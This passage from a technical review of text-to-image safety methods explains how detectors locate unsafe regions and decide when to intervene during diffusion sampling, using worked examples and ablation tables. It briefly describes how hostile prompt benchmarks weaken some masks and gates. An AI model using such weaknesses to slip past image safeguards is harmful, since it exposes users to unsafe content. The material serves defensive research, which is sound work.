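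### Leakage, a cat and Detect-and-Guide

A plain probe can mark the wrong parts of an image. When Li and colleagues first used the words "nude person", the map spread from the figure into the background, and it also marked a cat.

The spread into the background is called leakage. Li and colleagues attribute it to the text encoder, which mixes information among tokens, so the embedding of one word also contains some information from its neighbours and the special markers. The cat illustrates a lack of specificity, since "nude" has a broad meaning and a cat wears no clothes. A safeguard needs a map of what is both bare and human, which excludes clothed people, bare walls and the covered parts of a partly dressed body.

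DAG corrects the probe by adjusting its embedding, without changing the denoiser. For training, Li and colleagues generated images from prompts written by a language model and chose only eight, five unsafe and three safe. These include sculptures, paintings and photographs, and some contain dogs or cats. Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation tool, made masks of the bodies in the unsafe images, leaving out parts such as hair and faces. The safe images got empty masks.

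The team then ran the images through the denoiser and stored the features entering its cross-attention layers at all 50 denoising steps. For each stored state the probe c gives a map Â, which the loss compares with the true mask y:

L_CAM = average over images, steps, layers and probe tokens of Σ [ −onehot(y_hw) · log Â_hw ]

The sum runs over all locations (h, w), after the program has enlarged the map to the size of the image. A location adds more to the loss when the map gives its correct label a lower score. The probe can learn from the safe images only if the labels cover two classes, "unsafe" and "background", with 1 − Â as the score for background, though the printed formula doesn't show this. On that reading, a location on a naked torso with a score of 0.2 adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to the loss, and raising the score to 0.8 reduces this to 0.22. A location on the cat with a score of 0.7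 adds −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and lowering the score to 0.1 reduces this to 0.11. Each training step uses one unsafe and one safe image, so every adjustment that raises the scores on bare skin also has to keep them low on something harmless.

Five unsafe images are probably enough because training changes only the vectors of a short probe, and the denoiser already separates people from cats and skin from cloth. In the examples Li and colleagues show, the adjusted probe's map closely covers the figure but not the cat, and the probe also works on images outside the training set. A map from a single denoising step was good enough, whereas DAAM adds up maps over the whole run. DAG then applies its correction only where the map is at least 0.01.

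Extending the method to another concept takes about three labelled images. With probes for nudity, blood and weapons, DAG uses the highest of the three scores at each location. Li and colleagues also trained a probe for the cartoon dog Snoopy. The evidence for the quality of the maps is only visual, as the paper reports no measure of how closely they match the true regions.

### Training more of the detector

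DAG adjusts only the probe. Two methods from another group at Fudan University train more components but require a larger detector.

*Concept Replacer* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses a second copy of the denoiser as a localiser. The localiser takes the latent and a short description of the target, and training adjusts its key and value projections in both cross-attention and self-attention. Self-attention compares image locations with one another, without using the text. The training set has one or ten images with masks for each concept.

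Like DAG, Concept Replacer treats the resolutions differently. Zhang and colleagues found that the small maps separate concepts well but are coarse, while the large ones have fine detail but confuse neighbouring concepts. They combine the two as

A_cross = A_low + A_low · A_high

so detail from a large map counts only where the small map already has a high score. If A_low is 0.8 on the torso and 0.1 on the wall, and A_high is 0.5 at both, the results are 1.2 and 0.15. The benefit is small. In a test on faces, adding the large maps raised the average accuracy from 77.5 to 77.8 per cent.

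A second combination brings in self-attention:

M = vec(A_cross) · A_self

Here vec turns the cross-attention map into a single row of numbers. The product spreads each location's score to the locations that it attends to. Suppose the torso has a score of 0.8, the arm 0.2 and the wall 0.1. In self-attention the torso gives 0.6 of its weight to itself and 0.4 to the arm, the arm does the reverse, and the wall attends only to itself. The new scores are

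- torso: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56
- arm: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44
- wall: 0.1

The arm's value has more than doubled because the arm belongs with the torso, while the wall's value has not changed. A text probe that detects only the most typical part of a body can recover the rest this way.

Running a second denoiser takes a lot of computation, and the same researchers later replaced it with a lighter method. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small block to the frozen U-Net and feeds it features that the U-Net already computes. Instead of a written description, the block uses a few learned tokens, which are vectors that need not correspond to any word. One token might come to represent nudity and another violence. The block has its own query and key projections, and it combines cross-attention with self-attention by the same formula. To stop the mask from flickering,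 SafeCtrl mixes 30 per cent of the previous step's mask with 70 per cent of the new one. For example, if a location scored 0.9 in the previous mask and its new raw score is 0.1, its smoothed score is 0.34.

SafeCtrl's main selling point is that it needs no costly pixel-level annotations. That is true of the part that changes the image, which learns from pairs of whole images, one safe and one unsafe. It isn't true of the detector, whose loss uses true masks M′:

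L_detect = λ_ce · CE(A_cross, M′) + λ_mse · ‖M − M′‖²

CE is the cross-entropy, the same kind of penalty as in DAG, and the two λ are weights. The first term trains the tokens to respond to the right concept, and the second corrects the outline of the fused mask. In the reported accuracy tests, the detector was trained on ten images per concept, each with a mask. Labeling ten images is little work, but someone still has to decide where the unsafe part of each one begins and ends.

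### Text probes, image probes and families

EBSG needs no masks or training. It relies on a concept bank of short phrases and example images, divided into families. The families for sexual content, for instance, are naked body, sexual act, exposed body parts and suggestive pose. Violence has families for blood, weapons, physical combat and distress. Each phrase has a safe counterpart, which EBSG uses when it changes the image.

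For each family, EBSG computes one map from text and another from pictures. The text probe uses phrases such as "blood splatter" and "pool of blood" and follows the recipe described above. For the image probe, EBSG encodes the family's example pictures with CLIP, averages the vectors, and writes the average into one token position of an empty prompt. Each family has its own position, so a single pass yields a map for every family.

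One vector for a whole set of pictures can locate a region because each location in the image has its own query to compare with that vector. The denoiser was trained on text vectors in these positions, but now receives a vector from the image encoder. Kil and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the image vectors only to find regions, never to steer the picture.

The image probe helps with prompts such as "a dark exchange in an alley", which can produce an image of a drug deal without naming drugs. EBSG takes the higher of the two masks at each location, so either probe is enough to mark it. It then keeps only the family with the highest combined weight at each location, which prevents several families from correcting the same spot at once. For example, if the combined weight is 0.6 for "naked body" and 0.5 for "exposed body parts", the first family keeps its 0.6 and the second drops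 to zero.

The rule is applied again at every step, so the family assigned to a location can change. Kil and colleagues tracked the locations where both sexual and violent families were initially active in one image of a nude woman covered in blood. The rule assigned 97 per cent of these locations to sexual families at the start, but 72 per cent to violent families by step 20. A softer rule that blends the families in proportion to their weights did equally well when EBSG suppressed seven kinds of harm together, with an average safety rate of 73.3 per cent against 73.1, so the choice between the rules seems unimportant.

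The safety rate is the share of images that a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) rated safe or partly unsafe. Images without relevant content count against the method. Kil and colleagues tested what each probe contributes by removing one probe at a time and running 60 prompts from each of the seven I2P categories.

| Category | Both probes | Text only | Image only |
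|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| Violence | 88.3 | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| Self-harm | 58.3 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Shocking | 93.3 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| Illegal activity | 46.7 | 45.0 | 31.7 |
| Harassment | 63.3 | 65.0 | 40.0 |
| Hate | 66.7 | 55.0 | 66.7 |
| **Average** | **73.6** | **65.0** | **65.7** |

On average, EBSG works clearly better with both probes than with either one alone. For nudity, the choice of probe hardly matters, and the image probe needs only one example picture. For hate, more pictures help, up to about eight. The image probe helps most for self-harm and violence.

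Kil and colleagues credit the image probe with EBSG's large lead over SAFREE on harassment and hate, but EBSG did slightly better on harassment without the probe. The two scores, 63.3 and 65.0, differ by one image out of 60. Still, the lead on harassment evidently came from something other than the image probe. The researchers also ran the single-probe versions with settings chosen for the full method, and these versions might have done better with their own settings.

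Dividing a concept into families also helps. When Kil and colleagues pooled all the families of a concept into one, the average fell from 73.6 to 67.6 per cent, with the largest drop for self-harm and none for sexual content. Pooling makes both the concept and the direction of the correction less precise, so the drop can't be attributed to the mask alone. The target phrases don't have to be written with much care, since EBSG still reached 71.0 per cent using only the name of each family.

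### How accurate are the masks?

A safety rate measures the whole method, while intersection over union (IoU) tests the mask more directly. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area covered by either or both. If each region has 100 locations and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 67 per cent. The mean IoU averages this over several categories.

Both methods from the Fudan group have such figures. The tests use photographs of faces, cars and horses whose parts people have outlined. SLiMe, the comparison method, adapts Stable Diffusion to segmentation by learning word embeddings from a few examples.

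| Method | Training images | Faces | Cars | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCtrl | 10 | 78.3 | 72.1 | 65.7 |
| Concept Replacer | 10 | 78.1 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| SLiMe | 10 | 75.7 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
| Concept Replacer | 1 | 70.2 | 64.3 | – |
| SLiMe | 1 | 69.6 | 61.6 | – |

These are respectable results for so little training data. The compute-heavy second denoiser in Concept Replacer also seems to have been unnecessary, since the lighter SafeCtrl does at least as well. But the averages include large, easy regions. With ten training images, Concept Replacer reached 90 per cent for the face as a whole and 88 for the background, but 64 for eyebrows and 53 for number plates. Clothing reached 67 per cent with ten images and only 39 with one. The one-image result is worrying for a safeguard against nudity, which has to find the boundary between cloth and skin.

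The tests provide little evidence about unsafe content. Zhang and colleagues used faces, cars and horses as stand-ins because no large set of unsafe images with pixel-level masks was available. A wheel has a definite outline and looks much the same in every picture, but whether a knife is unsafe depends on who holds it and where it points. People could also reasonably disagree about whether the unsafe region should include the knife, the hand or the victim. The face and car tests also use only pictures of faces and cars, so a localiser never has to recognise that its target is absent, as a safeguard must with every harmless prompt.

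The test photographs were also far cleaner than the images a safeguard works on. Diffusion models number their noise levels from about 1,000, which is pure noise, down to 0. Concept Replacer's best scores on photographs are averages over levels 5, 50 and 100, where the image is almost clean. During generation it runs at levels 766, 726 and 666, roughly steps 12 to 17 of 50, because a replacement has to start early to take effect. SafeCtrl reports that accuracy across the whole range was low at first, then rose sharply and levelled off towards the end, for example below level 200. Concept Replacer's masks therefore probably score well below 78 per cent in actual use.

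One experiment offers indirect evidence on unsafe images. Zhang and colleagues ran SafeCtrl on I2P twice, once with its mask and once with the same suppression applied to the whole image. Stable Diffusion 2.1 without a safeguard produced 586 detections of nudity. Suppressing the whole image reduced this to 48, and suppressing only the masked region reduced it to 55. The mask must have covered nearly all of the nudity the detector could find, or far more than 55 detections would have remained. It also left out a good part of the image, since FID improved from 20.7 with whole-image suppression to 12.1 with the mask. This is reassuring about nudity, which tends to fill a large and obvious part of the picture.

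Better measurements seem feasible. DAG's developers produced masks for their unsafe training images automatically, and the same procedure, with some checking by hand, could produce a test set. Kil and colleagues show heat maps for EBSG and leave comparing them with the true regions to future work.

### Where the concept is, or where the token is used?

The cross-attention map for a word like "bear" often shows where the bear is in the image, but a token's map doesn't always match the thing the token names. Chen and colleagues describe a prompt that led to a picture of a nude girl, in which the token whose map most resembled that of "nude" was "on". Weakening "on" changed the whole figure, while weakening "girl" changed only her face.

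The map for "on" probably marked the nudity because the text encoder mixes information between words, which can attach the meaning of a phrase to an unremarkable word. A safeguard that searched the prompt for a suspicious token and used that token's map would have missed the map for "on", and one that weakened "on" would have changed much more than the nudity.

A probe partly avoids this problem. Its tokens don't affect the image, so a high score can only mean that the query at that location resembles the key for "nude". Whether that resemblance locates the concept depends on what the queries contain. In the tests on photographs, the localisers found eyes and wheels in faces and cars that no prompt had produced, so the denoiser's features must carry information about what is at each location. But both localisers used retrained projections to extract that information, whereas a plain text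 probe with the original projections produced the map that marked the cat.

Searching for a location makes little sense for some concepts. EBSG's families for harassment include "political mockery" and "hostile caricature", and those for self-harm include isolation. Mockery depends on who the figures are and how they relate to one another, and a scene may look lonely because of the empty space around the person. The probe still returns a map with a peak, because the rescaling guarantees one. Arbitrary masks for these concepts could explain why EBSG's safety rates for harassment and self-harm are well below those for nudity and gore, but so could a weak correction or a strict judge.

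## Finding the region from the image or the predicted noise

Besides using attention maps, which link places in the image to words, a safeguard can look for the concept in what the model produces. Disciplined Diffusion searches a provisional image. Several editing methods compare the denoiser's predictions made with and without a description, and two systems from 2026 use classifiers to recognise unsafe content while the image forms.

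### Disturbing one patch at a time

Zhang and colleagues call the second stage of Disciplined Diffusion re-encoding localisation. It starts once the retrieval stage has flagged a prompt and combined its nearest harmful neighbours into the reference embedding r. The system generates a complete provisional image x, which the user never sees, and encodes it into a latent z. It then divides the latent into N × N patches and adds noise to one patch at a time:

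z_ij = z + β (M_ij ⊙ ε)

Here M_ij is 1 inside patch (i, j) and 0 elsewhere, ε is random noise, β sets its strength, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder turns each disturbed latent into a picture x_ij, and CLIP's image encoder turns that picture into a vector. The system records how far the similarity S to the unsafe reference falls:

Δ_ij = max { 0, S(x, r) − S(x_ij, r) }

Suppose the provisional image has a similarity of 0.28 to r. If adding noise to the torso lowers this to 0.22, the torso patch gets a sensitivity of 0.06. If adding noise to the wall doesn't lower the similarity, the wall patch gets a sensitivity of zero.

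A patch counts as unsafe only if adding noise to it makes the whole picture less similar to the unsafe concept. This is a more direct test than an attention map, which can link nudity to a word like "on". But the test can fail when the concept appears more than once. In a picture with two naked figures, adding noise to one leaves the other intact, so the similarity may hardly drop for any single patch.

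The search needs one decoding and one CLIP encoding per patch, plus one encoding of the undisturbed image. An 8 × 8 grid, in which each patch covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 512 × 512 image, takes 64 decodings and 64 patch encodings. A 16 × 16 grid would take 256 of each. Zhang and colleagues describe their grid only as coarse. They call the extra computation negligible, but they also put it at "a small multiple of a single generation pass", which would at least double the time for a flagged prompt. The search runs only on prompts that the retrieval stage flags.

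The printed algorithm generates the full image first, then finds the unsafe region and blurs it. The paper's abstract instead places the search "during the diffusion process", and so does the discussion of the sample images, on the grounds that naked figures in the originals appear fully clothed in the output. Blurring cannot add clothes, so the samples probably come from a different version of the system. One advantage of searching a finished image is that CLIP learned from clean images and should judge them better than half-formed ones.

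### A threshold that always finds something

The sensitivities form a coarse map, and Disciplined Diffusion turns it into a hard mask with Otsu's method, a standard way of splitting an image into dark and light areas. For each possible threshold t, the method computes the variance between the two groups:

σ²(t) = a₀(t) a₁(t) [μ₀(t) − μ₁(t)]²

where a₀ and a₁ are the shares of values below and above the threshold, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages of the two groups. It chooses the threshold with the largest variance.

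For six patches with sensitivities of 0, 0, 1, 1, 6 and 8 hundredths, separating the two zeros from the rest gives a between-group variance of 3.6, separating the top two values gives 9.4, and separating only the highest gives 5.7. Otsu's method picks the split with the largest variance, so it marks the patches with 6 and 8.

If a harmless picture gives the same pattern with values a hundred times smaller, every variance shrinks by a factor of 10,000. The second is still the largest, so the method marks the same two patches. The system first sorts the sensitivities into discrete levels. Unless they all fall into one level, some split has a variance above zero, and the patches on its upper side go into the mask. Otsu's method therefore chooses where to divide the map without determining whether anything in the picture is unsafe.

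A false alarm in the retrieval stage will therefore still alter the image. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of sending every prompt straight to localisation. On harmless COCO prompts, their table shows the CLIP score falling from 24.45 with the full system to 23.60, though their discussion of the same test gives 24.4. It would be easy to add a minimum sensitivity below which the system leaves the image unchanged.

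### Can the reference be compared with a picture?

A text embedding can be meaningfully compared with an image only because CLIP's two encoders were trained together. But the reference r comes from the projection network g, which was trained only on prompts, and no term in its loss keeps its outputs comparable with image embeddings.

Suppose the embedding of "nudity" is (1, 0), a nude picture is (0.8, 0.6) and a harmless one is (0.6, 0.8). Their similarities to "nudity" are 0.8 and 0.6, so the nude picture correctly ranks higher. If g rotates every text embedding by 90 degrees, "nudity" becomes (0, 1) and the similarities become 0.6 and 0.8, so the harmless picture now ranks higher. The training loss would not change, because it depends only on the angles between prompt embeddings, which a rotation preserves.

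Whether this happens depends on how far g moves the embeddings. The four heat maps in the paper show high values on the chest and lower body, so some version of the comparison evidently works. A safer design would use g to find the harmful neighbours and then build r from their original CLIP embeddings.

### Differences in the predicted noise

Another way to find a region is to compare the denoiser's predictions with and without a description. The difference between them, which guidance already uses, is large in the places that the description affects.

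*DiffEdit* (Couairon, Verbeek and colleagues, 2022) used this to edit existing pictures. To turn a horse into a zebra, the method adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture and predicts that noise with the text "zebra" and again with "horse". The predictions differ on the animal's body but hardly at all in the background. The method repeats this with ten noise samples, discards extreme values, averages the differences, rescales them from 0 to 1, and marks everything above 0.5. This takes about 20 denoiser passes. The masks usually extend somewhat beyond the animal, which helps the edit blend in. The reference text can be empty, but one that resembles the query can give a better mask, so a safeguard might benefit from comparing "a naked person" with "a clothed person".

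*SEGA* (2023) applies the idea while an image is being generated. At each denoising step it computes

ψ = ε(z, c) − ε(z)

for a concept description c, and keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values, usually the top 1 to 5 per cent. Stable Diffusion's latent has four numbers at each of its 64 × 64 locations, or 16,384 in all, so the top 5 per cent is about 819 entries. Changing the style of a whole picture takes about 10 per cent. To suppress a concept, SEGA moves the predicted noise away from c in the selected entries. It needs no training, and each description costs one additional denoiser pass per step. With the same list of unsafe terms as SLD, it lowered the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 38 to 11 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

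SEGA selects a fixed percentage of entries, so it always selects something, as Otsu's method does. The consequences are milder with SEGA because it multiplies the correction by ψ, so a small difference leads to a small change. SLD uses a fixed threshold, which can leave every entry unchanged.

A noise difference shows where the description would change the picture, which may not be where the concept already appears. For a clothed person, the word "naked" might well make the largest difference on the clothes. This suits DiffEdit, which looks for what to change, but a safeguard needs other evidence that the image contains anything to suppress.

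Attention maps can supply part of that evidence. *LEDITS++* (2023) marks only the places where an attention map and a noise-difference map agree. In a test on everyday objects in COCO photographs, this intersection matched the true outlines clearly better than either map alone or DiffEdit's masks, and about as well as CLIPSeg, a model built for segmentation. In a safeguard, however, an intersection leaves in the picture any unsafe content that either map misses. EBSG instead marks a location if either its text probe or its image probe responds.

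The mask also depends on which two predictions are compared. Jain and colleagues found that hostile prompts bring the predictions for the user's prompt and for the unsafe description closer together. The distance was below 1.0 with a probability of 0.39 for Ring-A-Bell prompts, against 0.10 for harmless ones. A mask that marked large differences between these two predictions would therefore be weaker when the prompt was most dangerous. SEGA avoids this by comparing the prediction for the unsafe description with one made without any description.

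The "localized guidance" in the title of Jain and colleagues' paper is easy to mistake for a region mask. Their method changes the latent in proportion to

exp(−‖ε_p − ε_np‖² / 2σ²)

where ε_p and ε_np are the predictions for the prompt and the unsafe description. With σ = 1, this factor is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a distance of 3. It is a single number for the whole latent, so "localized" means that the method acts mainly when the predictions are close together, wherever in the picture the concept may be. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) likewise uses differences between noise predictions to estimate how strongly a concept is present in the image as a whole.

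### A classifier on the noisy latent

A classifier trained on labelled images can recognise a concept without a description of it. In *ASCG*, Kil, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one that works directly on the noisy latent. They generated 6,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, split equally among four classes: everyday objects and animals, clothed people, nude people, and clothed people with the kind of colour damage that excessive guidance causes. The classifier is a U-Net that takes the latent and the step number and scores each class.

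To find the region, ASCG uses Grad-CAM, a technique that traces a classifier's score back to places in its input. An intermediate layer of the classifier contains many feature maps A_k, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight α_k, the average amount by which the "nude" score would rise if the values in that map rose slightly. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

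s = max { 0, Σ α_k A_k }

Suppose one feature map has the value 3 on the torso and 0 on the wall, with a weight of 0.5, and another has the value 1 on the torso and 2 on the wall, with a weight of −0.2. The torso gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The wall gets −0.4, which becomes zero.

ASCG enlarges this map to the size of the latent and converts it into a mask m:

P = Φ((s − μ)/σ), and m = 1 where P ≥ τ_t, otherwise 0

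Here μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps the mean to 0.5 and one standard deviation above it to 0.84. With μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, the torso gets P = 0.96 and the wall 0.21, so a threshold of 0.5 marks only the torso. A harmless picture can have an empty mask if μ and σ come from the training images, as they do for ASCG's timing gate, but if they come from the picture itself, some places will always score high relative to the rest.

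The threshold τ_t follows a cosine curve over the denoising steps. Kil and colleagues report that lowering it as denoising proceeds makes the intervention stricter and more localised. But for a given map, a lower threshold marks more places, so any gain in precision must come from the map becoming sharper as the image forms.

The mask changes the strength of the guidance without switching it off elsewhere. ASCG multiplies the guidance by

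λ_strong · m + λ_weak · (1 − m)

so places outside the mask still receive a weaker push.

Kil and colleagues tested the timing gate and the mask separately, measuring the share of images that Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, classified as safe or only partly nude.

| Timing gate | Spatial mask | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.646 | 0.866 | 0.531 |
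| Yes | No | 0.671 | 0.845 | 0.525 |
| No | Yes | 0.747 | 0.852 | 0.555 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.835 | 0.887 | 0.590 |

On Ring-A-Bell, adding the mask to the gate raised the score from 0.671 to 0.835, or 13 more images out of 79. The gains on the other two sets were 4 and 6.5 percentage points. The mask's accuracy may not explain all of the improvement, because the versions without a mask also lack λ_strong and λ_weak. If λ_strong is greater than 1, the mask makes the guidance on the figure stronger as well as more selective.

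The result also depends on which model judges the images. NudeNet flagged 69.6 per cent of ASCG's images on Ring-A-Bell, slightly more than the 68.4 per cent it flagged without any safeguard. Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet wrongly flags swimwear and sports clothes. This is plausible, since by Qwen3-VL's count ASCG reduced full nudity on these prompts from 75 to 9 per cent, while 44 per cent of its images were still partly nude. For an operator who wants no partial nudity, ASCG would be much less useful than the score of 0.835 suggests.

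### Auditing a decoded picture

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) decodes the latent at selected denoising steps and passes the resulting image to a separate network, the auditor. The auditor is built on ResNet-101, an image classifier already trained to recognise everyday objects. To train it further, the team assembled 82,000 pairs of images and prompts from eight public datasets and used a vision-language model to label each image as safe, nudity or violence. They excluded borderline images to avoid training the auditor on doubtful labels.

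The auditor divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and gives each cell a risk score. GuardPaint enlarges this map to 512 × 512 pixels, marks everything above the 85th percentile, and softens the edges before repainting the region. Each original cell covers about 73 × 73 pixels, so the outline is rough.

Because the threshold is a percentile, GuardPaint initially marks about 15 per cent of the picture whenever the auditor raises an alarm, although a later stage can enlarge the area. The initial mask therefore includes much of the area around a knife that covers 2 per cent of the image, and misses most of a nude figure that fills 40 per cent. Using a fixed risk score as the threshold would let the region vary in size with the content.

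On held-out images the auditor was 88 per cent accurate. It recognised 89 per cent of violent images but 78 per cent of images with nudity. These figures measure whether it classifies whole images correctly, not whether it marks the right place. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that the maps get worse for highly stylised art, unusual lighting and dense crowds, where they may include safe areas or miss unsafe ones.

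If the auditor finds nothing, an audited step requires one decoding and one pass through the auditor. If it raises an alarm, the step takes 7 to 8 seconds on an A6000 graphics card for the older U-Net models and about 20 seconds for FLUX.1. For the U-Net models, five trial repairs of about 1.4 seconds each take up nearly all of that time, so finding the region takes little time by comparison. The recommended setting audits the last two steps.

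### Training data, cost and the wording of the prompt

| Method | Training data | Work needed to find the region | Role of the user's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplined Diffusion | Prompts labelled safe or unsafe | A full generation, then N² decodings and CLIP encodings | Determines r, and so what the search looks for |
| DiffEdit | None | About 20 denoiser passes on an existing image | None, unless the prompt serves as the reference text |
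| SEGA | None | One denoiser pass per description at each step | Only through the latent |
| ASCG | 6,000 labelled images | A forward and a backward pass through the classifier at each step | Only through the latent |
| GuardPaint | 82,000 labelled images | One decoding and one auditor pass per audited step | Only through the picture |

ASCG and GuardPaint need far more images than DAG, which learned from eight, but each image needs only a label for the whole image, not an outline of the unsafe part. A classifier trained this way may mark only the part it used to classify the image. If bare breasts are enough to identify a nude, for example, the map may leave out the legs. Adding a new kind of harm also requires collecting images and training again, while SEGA needs only a new description.

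Disciplined Diffusion depends most on the prompt, even though it searches an image. In the example of the man asleep in a pool of red paint, r will not represent gore if the prompt's nearest harmful neighbours have nothing to do with blood. The search will then target the wrong content, even though the image plainly resembles a murder scene. GuardPaint's auditor uses the prompt only to check whether a repair still matches it, so an innocent description cannot directly lower the risk scores.

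Training labels matter more when a classifier does not use the prompt. GuardPaint's labelling rules count classical artwork with nudity as safe, and many I2P prompts produce nudity in that style. An auditor that has learned this rule well should leave such images unchanged, but Dhoot and colleagues include an oil painting of a nude Greek sculpture among their examples of unsafe images that GuardPaint repairs.

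## Deciding when to intervene during sampling

Besides a concept to suppress and a region to suppress it in, a method also needs a starting step. The first denoising steps settle the layout of the picture, so intervening then can give the user a different picture. The latent is also mostly noise at that stage, which makes it hard to examine. In the last steps the content is easy to recognise, but each step changes so little that a naked figure tends to stay naked even if the method intervenes.

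The simplest compromise is a fixed warm-up, a set number of steps before the correction starts. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li et al.) lists warm-ups of 5 steps for its own method, DAG, 10 for SEGA, and 7, 10 or 15 for SLD, depending on the setting. Newer methods use a gate, a test during sampling that switches the correction on only when there are signs of the concept.

### What early and late checks cost

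*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of this trade-off. Its method predicts the finished image partway through the run, and a vision-language model checks that prediction for a list of concepts. If the model detects one, the method applies a correction in the remaining steps. The team tested different check times on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 50 steps, using I2P prompts chosen because they produced especially explicit images.

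| Steps completed at the check | Images with nudity (%) |
|---|---|
| No check | 61.5 |
| 0 | 58.0 |
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 22.0 |
| 30 | 40.0 |
| 40 | 53.5 |
| 10 and 30 | 4.0 |

A check before the first step has almost no effect because there is only noise to examine. Checks past the midpoint detect nearly every unsafe image, but too few steps remain to change it. A single check works best a fifth of the way through the run, and a second catches much of what the first missed. Checking at the same two fractions of the run also worked with 10 to 1,000 steps, leaving nudity in 2.5 to 4 per cent of images.

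The check depends on a prediction of the final latent from the current one:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where ε̂ is the guided noise prediction. An ordinary denoising step removes a little of the predicted noise, while this formula removes all of it at once. It also multiplies any error in ε̂ by √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t. Early in the run, when ᾱ_t might be 0.01, that factor is about 10. It falls to 1 when ᾱ_t reaches 0.5 and to 0.33 at 0.9. Even so, bodies and birds become visible in the predicted image while the latent itself still looks like noise. Painting styles take longer.

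A check can detect an unsafe figure only once the figure has formed, and by then a weak correction won't remove it. When Meng and colleagues replaced their own correction with a negative prompt after detection, 48.5 per cent of images still contained nudity, compared with 18.5 per cent when they applied the same prompt from the first step.

Late correction may also require changing more than the unsafe region. Concept Corrector changes only a masked region after the first check, but the whole image after the second. Keeping the mask after the second check raised the share of images with nudity from 4 to 10 per cent. The evidence is mixed, though, because with a single check after 30 steps, the masked and whole-image versions both left nudity in 40 per cent of images.

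The vision-language model adds about 5 seconds to a generation time of 3.5 seconds. Small specialised detectors cut the added time to 0.7 seconds and left nudity in 4.5 per cent of images. The same detectors scored the results, so the 4.5 per cent figure is probably too low.

### EBSG's gate

EBSG, the method with families of unsafe phrases and pictures, tests for the concept without predicting an image. At each step, Kil and colleagues compute two directions in the predicted noise:

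d_c = ε(z, c) − ε(z) and d_h = ε(z, h) − ε(z)

Here c is the user's prompt and h is the average embedding of several keywords for the unsafe concept. The gate opens when the cosine similarity between d_c and d_h exceeds a threshold τ, meaning the prompt pushes the image in much the same direction as the concept would.

Suppose the concept's direction is (4, 3). A prompt with direction (3, 4) has a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96 with it, and a prompt with direction (4, −3) has a cosine of 7/25 = 0.28. A threshold of 0.6 would open the gate only for the first prompt. The concept's and the prompt's directions both depend on the current latent, so the gate can stay closed for an indirect prompt at first and open later, when the picture begins to resemble the concept.

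Once the gate opens, it stays open until the end of the run. Kil and colleagues do this for stability, because a successful correction could otherwise lower the cosine, close the gate and let the concept return. However, a single false alarm then leads to intervention at every later step.

The gate uses one broad description per concept, such as sexual content as a whole, while the correction uses the narrower families. A broad description is more likely to match any form of the concept, and precision matters less before the method starts changing the image.

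### Why acting at every step can make safety worse

When Kil and colleagues removed the gate, so that EBSG intervened at every step, its average safety rate over seven I2P categories fell from 73.6 to 63.8 per cent and its CLIP score fell from 0.255 to 0.240. Most of the loss in safety came from a few categories. The safety rate for shocking content fell from 93.3 to 63.3 per cent, a drop of 18 images out of 60, while the rate for sexual content stayed at 98.3 per cent. For illegal activity, the version without the gate produced three more safe images.

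More intervention gives less safety, which Kil and colleagues attribute to over-intervention. The way EBSG works suggests how this happens. In the first steps there is no figure or pool of blood to find, but the rescaled attention map still has a peak somewhere. The method pushes that part of the noise towards a safe counterpart such as "clothed person", and the denoiser builds the rest of the picture around the result. Repeated over 50 steps, this can produce an image that has little to do with the prompt.

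The safety rate counts irrelevant images as failures, so they probably account for some of the lost ten points, and the lower CLIP score fits that explanation. An operator who cares only about keeping unsafe images from users might see a smaller difference between the two versions.

### ASCG's gate

In *ASCG*, Kil and colleagues take the gate from the same classifier that finds the region. They average its saliency map for the "nude" class over the whole latent, which gives a single number s̄, and convert it to

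P̄ = Φ((s̄ − μ)/σ)

This is the formula ASCG uses for its mask, except that μ and σ here describe the average saliency on the training set. The method intervenes at a step only if P̄ is greater than 0.1. Unlike EBSG, it repeats this check at every step.

The threshold of 0.1 is very permissive. Φ equals 0.1 at 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so a latent with below-average saliency can easily trigger intervention. With μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.10, for instance, the method intervenes at a saliency of 0.20 (P̄ = 0.16) but not at 0.15 (P̄ = 0.07). If the values follow a normal distribution, about 90 per cent of latents like those used to compute μ and σ will exceed the threshold. That would be sensible if these statistics came only from nude images, but if they came from the full mixture of training images, the threshold would hardly restrict intervention.

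ASCG's ablation fits the second possibility better. The gate helped on all three prompt sets when the mask was used, most on Ring-A-Bell, where it gained seven images out of 79. Without the mask, the gate made little difference, and results were slightly worse on two of the three sets.

### How early unsafe content becomes detectable

Meng and colleagues' results support checking after about 10 of 50 steps. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* found a usable signal even earlier by comparing activations with and without the prompt, both of which the denoiser already computes for classifier-free guidance.

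Li and colleagues take the difference at one layer in the middle of the network. For each channel they keep the mean and the root mean square. The mean alone is not enough because a channel with the values 2 and −2 has a mean of zero, like a channel that does not respond at all, but its root mean square is 2. A linear classifier then turns these numbers into a risk score. The team trained a separate classifier for each image model and kind of harm, using 144 examples of the concept, 256 harmless examples and no hostile prompts.

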